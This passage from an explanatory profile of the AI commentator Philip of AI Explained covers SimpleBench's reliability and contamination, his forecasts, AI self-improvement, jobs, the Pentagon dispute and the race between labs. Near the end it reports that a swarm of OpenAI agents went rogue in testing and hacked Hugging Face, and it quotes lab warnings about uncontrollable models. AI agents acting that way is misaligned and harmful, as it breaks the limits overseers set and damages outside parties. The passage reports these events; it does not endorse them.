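Sane and McLean tried to raise the scores without changing the models. Their system, which resembles SmartGPT, has the model write one reasoning step at a time, with instructions to consider real-world factors. After each step, the model checks its work against logic, the details of the problem and the laws of physics, and rewrites the step if it finds a fault. At the end, it compares several lines of reasoning, looks for unstated assumptions and picks an answer. GPT-4o's score rose from 20% to 36%, and Claude 3 Opus's from 22% to 42%.

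Those large gains come from a tiny test. The two engineers used only the ten public questions, five times each, so each question is worth ten points. Claude 3 Opus gained ten right answers overall, nine of them from two questions. One was the first in the set, apparently the ice cube question, and instructing a model to check the laws of physics comes close to telling it that ice melts. GPT-4o also went from no right answers to four out of five on that question.

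The ten questions are also a poor stand-in for the full test. With ordinary prompts, o1-preview scored 34% on the ten questions and 41.7% on the full test, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 52% and 41.4%. Philip's team tried a tailored prompt of its own on some models and reported only slight improvements. If better prompts do help, the leaderboard understates what the models can do, so this objection doesn't support the view that people are still ahead.

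### Secret questions

Outsiders can't inspect about 203 of the 213 questions, so they can't find errors in them the way Philip and Josh Stapleton found errors in MMLU, which anybody could read. Philip wrote on his first page that people with PhDs in several fields had vetted the questions. But even a few errors would matter, because six faulty questions are worth 2.8 points, about the size of Fable 5.1's lead.

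The public sample has at least one small error: two of the six options in the sandwich question, as Sane and McLean print it, are identical. OpenAI's models detected the duplicate, but the Claude models didn't. Both options are wrong, so the right answer is unaffected, but the error suggests that the vetting wasn't perfect. Epoch AI's figures aren't an independent check, because Epoch relies on the creators of outside benchmarks to verify the results.

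The questions aren't completely secret, because Philip has to send them to a company's servers to test its models there. Five runs of 213 questions come to 1,065 prompts per model, and the November 2025 leaderboard included 16 models from OpenAI, nine from Anthropic and eight from Google. A company that kept those prompts wouldn't have the official answers, but its staff could work out most of them in an afternoon. There is no evidence that any company has done this. A company wouldn't need to, since it could write thousands of similar brainteasers and train its models on those.

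### The "downfall of benchmarks"

Philip raised a broader version of that worry in February 2026, in AI Explained's *Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Downfall of Benchmarks*. Google's model had just set a new SimpleBench record, and he asked whether benchmarks in general could still measure machine intelligence.

His argument, according to two automated summaries, starts from how companies now train models. They first pre-train a model on a huge mass of text, then post-train it for particular kinds of work. According to Video Highlight's *Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Downfall of Benchmarks*, Philip said that pre-training now takes only 20% of the computing power. According to Summify's summary of the same title, he concluded that a company can push a model far ahead in one field without improving it much elsewhere, so a comparison between two models depends heavily on which field the test covers.

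His own leaderboard fits that. The newer GPT-4o scored seven points below GPT-4 Turbo, and Philip and Hemang guessed that OpenAI had tuned GPT-4o for mathematics and coding at the expense of broader reasoning. GPT-5.1 also scored below GPT-5. Some users were lukewarm about Gemini 3.1 Pro despite its scores. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi wrote that most people he had in mind tried it briefly and all reacted with "It's a Gemini model."

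The argument applies to SimpleBench as much as to any other test. If post-training can lift one field at a time, everyday brainteasers may be one of those fields, and a score of 86.6% may partly reflect training on similar questions. But Philip hasn't given up on benchmarks. An earlier episode, *Gemini Exponential, Demis Hassabis' ‘Proto-AGI’ coming, but …*, has a chapter titled "So Benchmarks are fake? No". In Signal to Noise, he argued that no single score can show which model is best, and that tests of knowledge reveal more about practical use than about raw intelligence.

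Averages also hide inconsistency, which newer tests have begun to measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test, has 544 prompts that people find easy, some with images, in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly, on every attempt, the average fell to 85.8%. A model that scores 80% on SimpleBench might answer the same four-fifths of the questions correctly on every run, or it might get every question wrong one time in five. Its AVG@5 score would be the same in both cases. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers in Google's test involved visual perception, which SimpleBench doesn't cover because it is text-only.

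## What does Philip think about the pace and the risks of AI?

Philip expects AI models to keep improving for a long time and takes the risks seriously, but he doesn't appear to have published a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) or a probability of catastrophe. AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ. The dates and warnings in his video titles usually come from other people. "AGI in 2026" was Sam Altman's claim, from a Time magazine feature, and "proto-AGI" came from Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind. Automated summaries can leave out these attributions. For example, Summify's summary of the August 2026 Altman video mentions concerns "as AGI approaches by 2026" without attributing the date.

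Philip may avoid giving a date for AGI because he doubts that it is a clear target. In his April 2026 video *GPT 5.5 Arrives, DeepSeek V4 Drops, and the Compute War Intensifies*, he asked what the term means when a model's ability varies so much from one field to the next. A version of GPT-5.4 tuned for clinicians had scored 59% on a medical benchmark, while the newer GPT-5.5 scored about 52%. Philip argued that this shouldn't happen if models had one general intelligence. That goes too far, because general ability and specialist training can both matter. Still, if he thinks progress is this uneven, he has good reason not to name a year.

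### Why he expects more progress

At the end of his AI Explained video of 10 July 2026, Philip said that model improvement was "much closer to the start than the end". He admitted this was a cliché and gave one numerical reason for believing it, based on the size of models. People usually measure a model's size by counting its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Parameters | Status of the figure |
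|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | just under 2 trillion | Philip states it as fact, but OpenAI never published it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 4 trillion | guess |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 10 trillion | guess |
| A future model | 100 trillion to 1 quadrillion | speculation |

If the guesses about its size are right, Fable is only five or six times as big as GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in August 2022. Philip said the computing power available to AI companies had grown more than a hundredfold since then. Companies had used the extra power to serve more people (OpenAI's audience had grown from a few million to a billion), to add images, voice and video, and to run AI agents that now spent hours on single tasks. Once new hardware arrives, or usage levels off, companies could use the spare capacity for much bigger models.

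The gap is smaller than he suggests. The computing power needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, and developers usually increase both together. A hundredfold increase in computing power would therefore allow a model about ten times as big, trained on about ten times as much data. By Philip's figures, Fable is already more than halfway to that size.

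Size has also mattered less than his argument implies. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, slightly fewer than his figure for GPT-4, and uses only 49 billion of them at a time. It scored 61.2% on SimpleBench in April, while GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, had scored about 25%. Since models have improved this much without growing, progress doesn't have to wait for bigger ones, which supports Philip's conclusion better than his own reason does.

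### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Philip was more cautious about self-improvement, which means using AI models to build better ones faster. According to a summary of his February 2026 AI Explained video on Claude Opus 4.6, he said AI couldn't yet replace even entry-level researchers. He also thought the answers to a staff survey on the question were inconsistent and depended on whom the company asked and how.

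In April Philip reported that OpenAI saw no plausible chance of GPT-5.5 reaching the company's "high" risk level for self-improvement. One test used 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had each taken people hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5 solved about half, roughly the same as its predecessor, and its success rate on day-long problems was about 6%. Philip concluded that AI was in a period of "incremental gains in the most lucrative domains". He contrasted this with the "country of geniuses" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to become.

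By July, OpenAI was claiming that its models were accelerating its own research. Its staff were using about a hundred times as much AI computing for internal coding, and Sol had supposedly done the post-training of the smaller Luna. Philip asked how much human help Sol had needed and whether OpenAI's researchers would have done the job better. He estimated that OpenAI's research might be going 20–30% faster than a year earlier, which he called a "big maybe".

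He didn't explain how he reached that figure. He cited Anthropic's system card for Mythos as support and considered it more honest. The card described the productivity gain as "about an order of magnitude short" of what Anthropic would need to double its research speed. That is a useful warning against equating heavy use of AI with fast research, but it came from a different company and concerned a model from three months earlier.

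The companies' own forecasts are far bolder. According to *Monday AI Radar 23*, Anthropic says it could fully automate AI research as soon as early 2027, and OpenAI expects a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Philip's estimate describes the speed of research in mid-2026, so it doesn't contradict these forecasts. The disagreement is over how quickly a modest gain could grow. The 20–30% gain could soon become much larger if each new model made the next one arrive sooner, or it might stay modest for years if human review, experiments or a shortage of chips kept holding researchers back.

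His tone changed that autumn. According to Summify's *GPT 6 Astra, so good even OpenAI are worried*, he described Astra as more than an incremental update and said that monthly progress was accelerating. It also mentions an OpenAI researcher whose work Astra had sped up considerably. On 24 September Philip asked how close automated AI research was, and said that the companies "both warn about, and promise" it. He titled his 10 November video on Claude Fable 5.2 "The Self-Improvement Loop Keeps Loopin'".

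None of this includes a new estimate to replace 20–30%. The titles are also weak evidence that he changed his mind, since he had already called a video "AI Improves at Self-improving" in May 2025. He probably did come to expect self-improvement sooner, but how much sooner is unclear.

### His record as a forecaster

Philip makes few testable forecasts. His clearest early one, that GPT-4 would probably pass 95% on MMLU within a year, was too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent. Philip reported its publication in a Signal to Noise headline on 4 April 2025. He attributed the 2027 date to Kokotajlo and gave no date of his own.

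That November, Philip suggested in Signal to Noise that if AI became a cheap commodity, the world "might simultaneously get AGI and a stock-market burst". Chinese companies were releasing models that anyone could download and run, and these were catching up with the best private ones. Around the same time, in the notes reproduced in Audible's *Bubble or No Bubble, AI Keeps Progressing*, he told listeners not to let headlines about bubbles distract them from real advances.

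Philip was right that the free models would stay close to the best ones. In April 2026, DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind them, and Philip estimated that it cost about a tenth as much. But his April video also covered a severe shortage of computing power. Anthropic hadn't expected so much demand, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted that the shortage would continue. Cheap rivals can reduce profits, but technology bubbles usually burst because of a glut, and computing power was scarce.

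His fullest outlook is AI Explained's *What the Freakiness of 2025 in AI Tells Us About 2026*, from 23 December 2025. He had published "You Are Being Told Contradictory Things About AI" less than three weeks earlier. According to Summify's summary of the outlook, he expected two developments to matter in 2026:

- "Lateral productivity", in which a model that falls short of the best experts still greatly helps people from outside the field.
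- Automated discovery, in which a model proposes solutions, software tests them and the model builds on the best. Google's AlphaEvolve already worked this way on computer code.

Both held up well. Anthropic ran a test for Fable 5 in which three teams of general biologists used the model to design a scientific protocol against an imaginary pathogen. Two of them beat leading specialists, and they took 16 hours to do work that normally takes months, according to Summify. Three teams is a tiny sample, but the result is an example of what he meant by lateral productivity.

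Philip's December forecast about AI discoveries was better than his judgement four months later. In April he complained that company leaders kept talking about curing Alzheimer's, though none had shown a positive breakthrough even a hundredth as important. He allowed that they might soon. That summer he described mathematical results that people would call genius if a human had produced them. "Incremental gains" no longer described the field, although his complaint about Alzheimer's still stood because the results were in mathematics, not medicine.

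In the December video, Philip also warned against reading too much into a popular chart from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The chart shows METR's estimates of how long a task can be, measured by the time a person would need, before a model usually fails at it. People were extending the trend line into 2027 and beyond, but Philip pointed out that the chart was based on few tasks and had wide margins of error. In the video's notes, he linked to a critic's guide to gaming it.

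Philip made his best prediction in July, after an OpenAI model swept a competitive coding test. He said that models will soon master any field in which a computer can check the answers. At the time, Sol was scoring 8% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract pattern recognition. Eight weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 99% on ARC-AGI-3 and 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

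### Jobs

Philip thinks that AI can already automate much of the repeatable work people do on computers, and that such work makes up more of the economy than most people realise. In April he expected a "massive boost" to office workers' productivity but left open whether companies would respond by laying people off. He was more confident that one person could soon reach as many customers as a medium-sized company, and that by 2030 almost everyone would probably be making software by describing it in plain language.

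Philip is cautious about the bolder claims about unemployment. In January 2026 he covered Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a tool for office tasks, and asked whether the hype about automating all white-collar work was justified. In his notes he linked an Oxford Economics report that calls the evidence of AI upsetting the job market "patchy". Two weeks later he summarised an essay in which Amodei warned of economic displacement within one to two years, and he also linked an interview with Hassabis for balance.

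In July, Philip wondered whether finance and many other office jobs might go "AI first" by the end of 2026, now a few weeks away, with a model doing each task and a person checking it. He argued that programming had gone that way before any model reached 90% on the hardest coding benchmarks, so a score of 54% on a test of office work needn't rule it out. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can run code to see whether it works, whereas a bad financial judgement may take months to show.

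According to the summary of his Fable 5 video, Philip also predicted that AI will routinely review human decisions in law, finance and medicine, and that companies might face lawsuits for skipping the AI check. Yet Fable had just failed 83% of the tasks on Automation Bench, the test of office workflows. Philip trusted neither people nor models alone, and expected each to catch some of the other's mistakes.

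### War and the Pentagon

On his Big Think page, Philip writes that armies have always adopted new technology, but truly intelligent AI would be "a different beast entirely". He had already raised the subject in April 2024, when he asked in a Signal to Noise headline whether DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, had joined the Defense Department.

In February 2026 Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, in a dispute over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon set a deadline, and Philip published a video that day asking whether the government would force Anthropic to make a version of Claude for war. He also covered a petition by Google and OpenAI employees, which he thought "could change everything, or nothing".

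Philip covered both Anthropic's refusal of a military contract on principle and its decision, in the same week, to loosen its own safety rules. Viewers who heard only about the contract would have thought better of the company. He spent the last two and a half minutes of the video on the change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it had set itself for developing more dangerous models. His notes link a Time article that described the change as dropping the company's "flagship safety pledge".

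A week later, he spent about ten minutes of a 22-minute video on GPT-5.4 discussing the dispute, and only four on the model's main results. He listed the news under "less encouraging developments". He linked reports that the Pentagon considered Anthropic a supplier risk and that American forces were using Claude in Iran. He also linked documents that embarrassed both companies, including an article on OpenAI's 2024 turn to military work, Amodei's leaked memo attacking OpenAI, and Anthropic's later apology. His selection plainly shows his unease, but he doesn't seem to have proposed a rule on which military uses to allow.

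### The race between companies

Philip has long been suspicious of the argument that a company must hurry because its rivals will. In January 2025, a newsletter issue he shared with the journalist Ben Dickson summed up Amodei's position as "Beat China with Self-Improving AI" and added "no red flags there".

By autumn 2026, many people inside the companies shared the worry. Axios (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents went rogue during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman told Axios that safety work would now probably set the speed of releases. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs seemed "absurd" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #78*).

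Philip responded on 16 September with "What AI Researchers Saw, Before Their Demand to 'Pace' AI", which went through six trends that worried the researchers. "Demand" is a little strong, because the text quoted by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Someone can support developing those tools without wanting to use them yet. Philip's next videos on the subject continued to focus on the companies' warnings that controlling models was now "hell", that the race made a breach "inevitable", and that "we may release models we can't control".

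He reports these warnings prominently but rarely recommends a policy. His firmest advice is still that a person should approve any irreversible action by an AI. He doesn't appear to have endorsed the employees' statement, a pause or any particular law.

No prominent critic seems to have challenged Philip's views on risk by name, but some arguments about AI companies apply to him too. One is that he is too alarmed because he repeats warnings that also serve as advertising. Altman made that case against Anthropic in April, calling its presentation of Mythos "incredible marketing". Philip played the clip and partly agreed, saying that many headlines about Mythos's hacking ability were overblown. The objection was weaker by September, because by then Altman was warning about his own company's models and a company had suffered a real attack.

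The opposite complaint, that he sees AI from the companies' point of view, is harder to dismiss. Summify lists 24 of his videos from 19 November 2025 to 10 November 2026, and 18 of the titles name an AI company, one of its products or its boss. His podcast description presents "the arrival of smarter-than-human AI" as a fact, as the companies do to investors, though sceptics dispute it. He does criticise individual companies, and his notes on Amodei's essay link to a LessWrong post arguing that Anthropic is untrustworthy unless its governance changes. But the companies still largely determine his topics, because he builds most of his videos around their releases.
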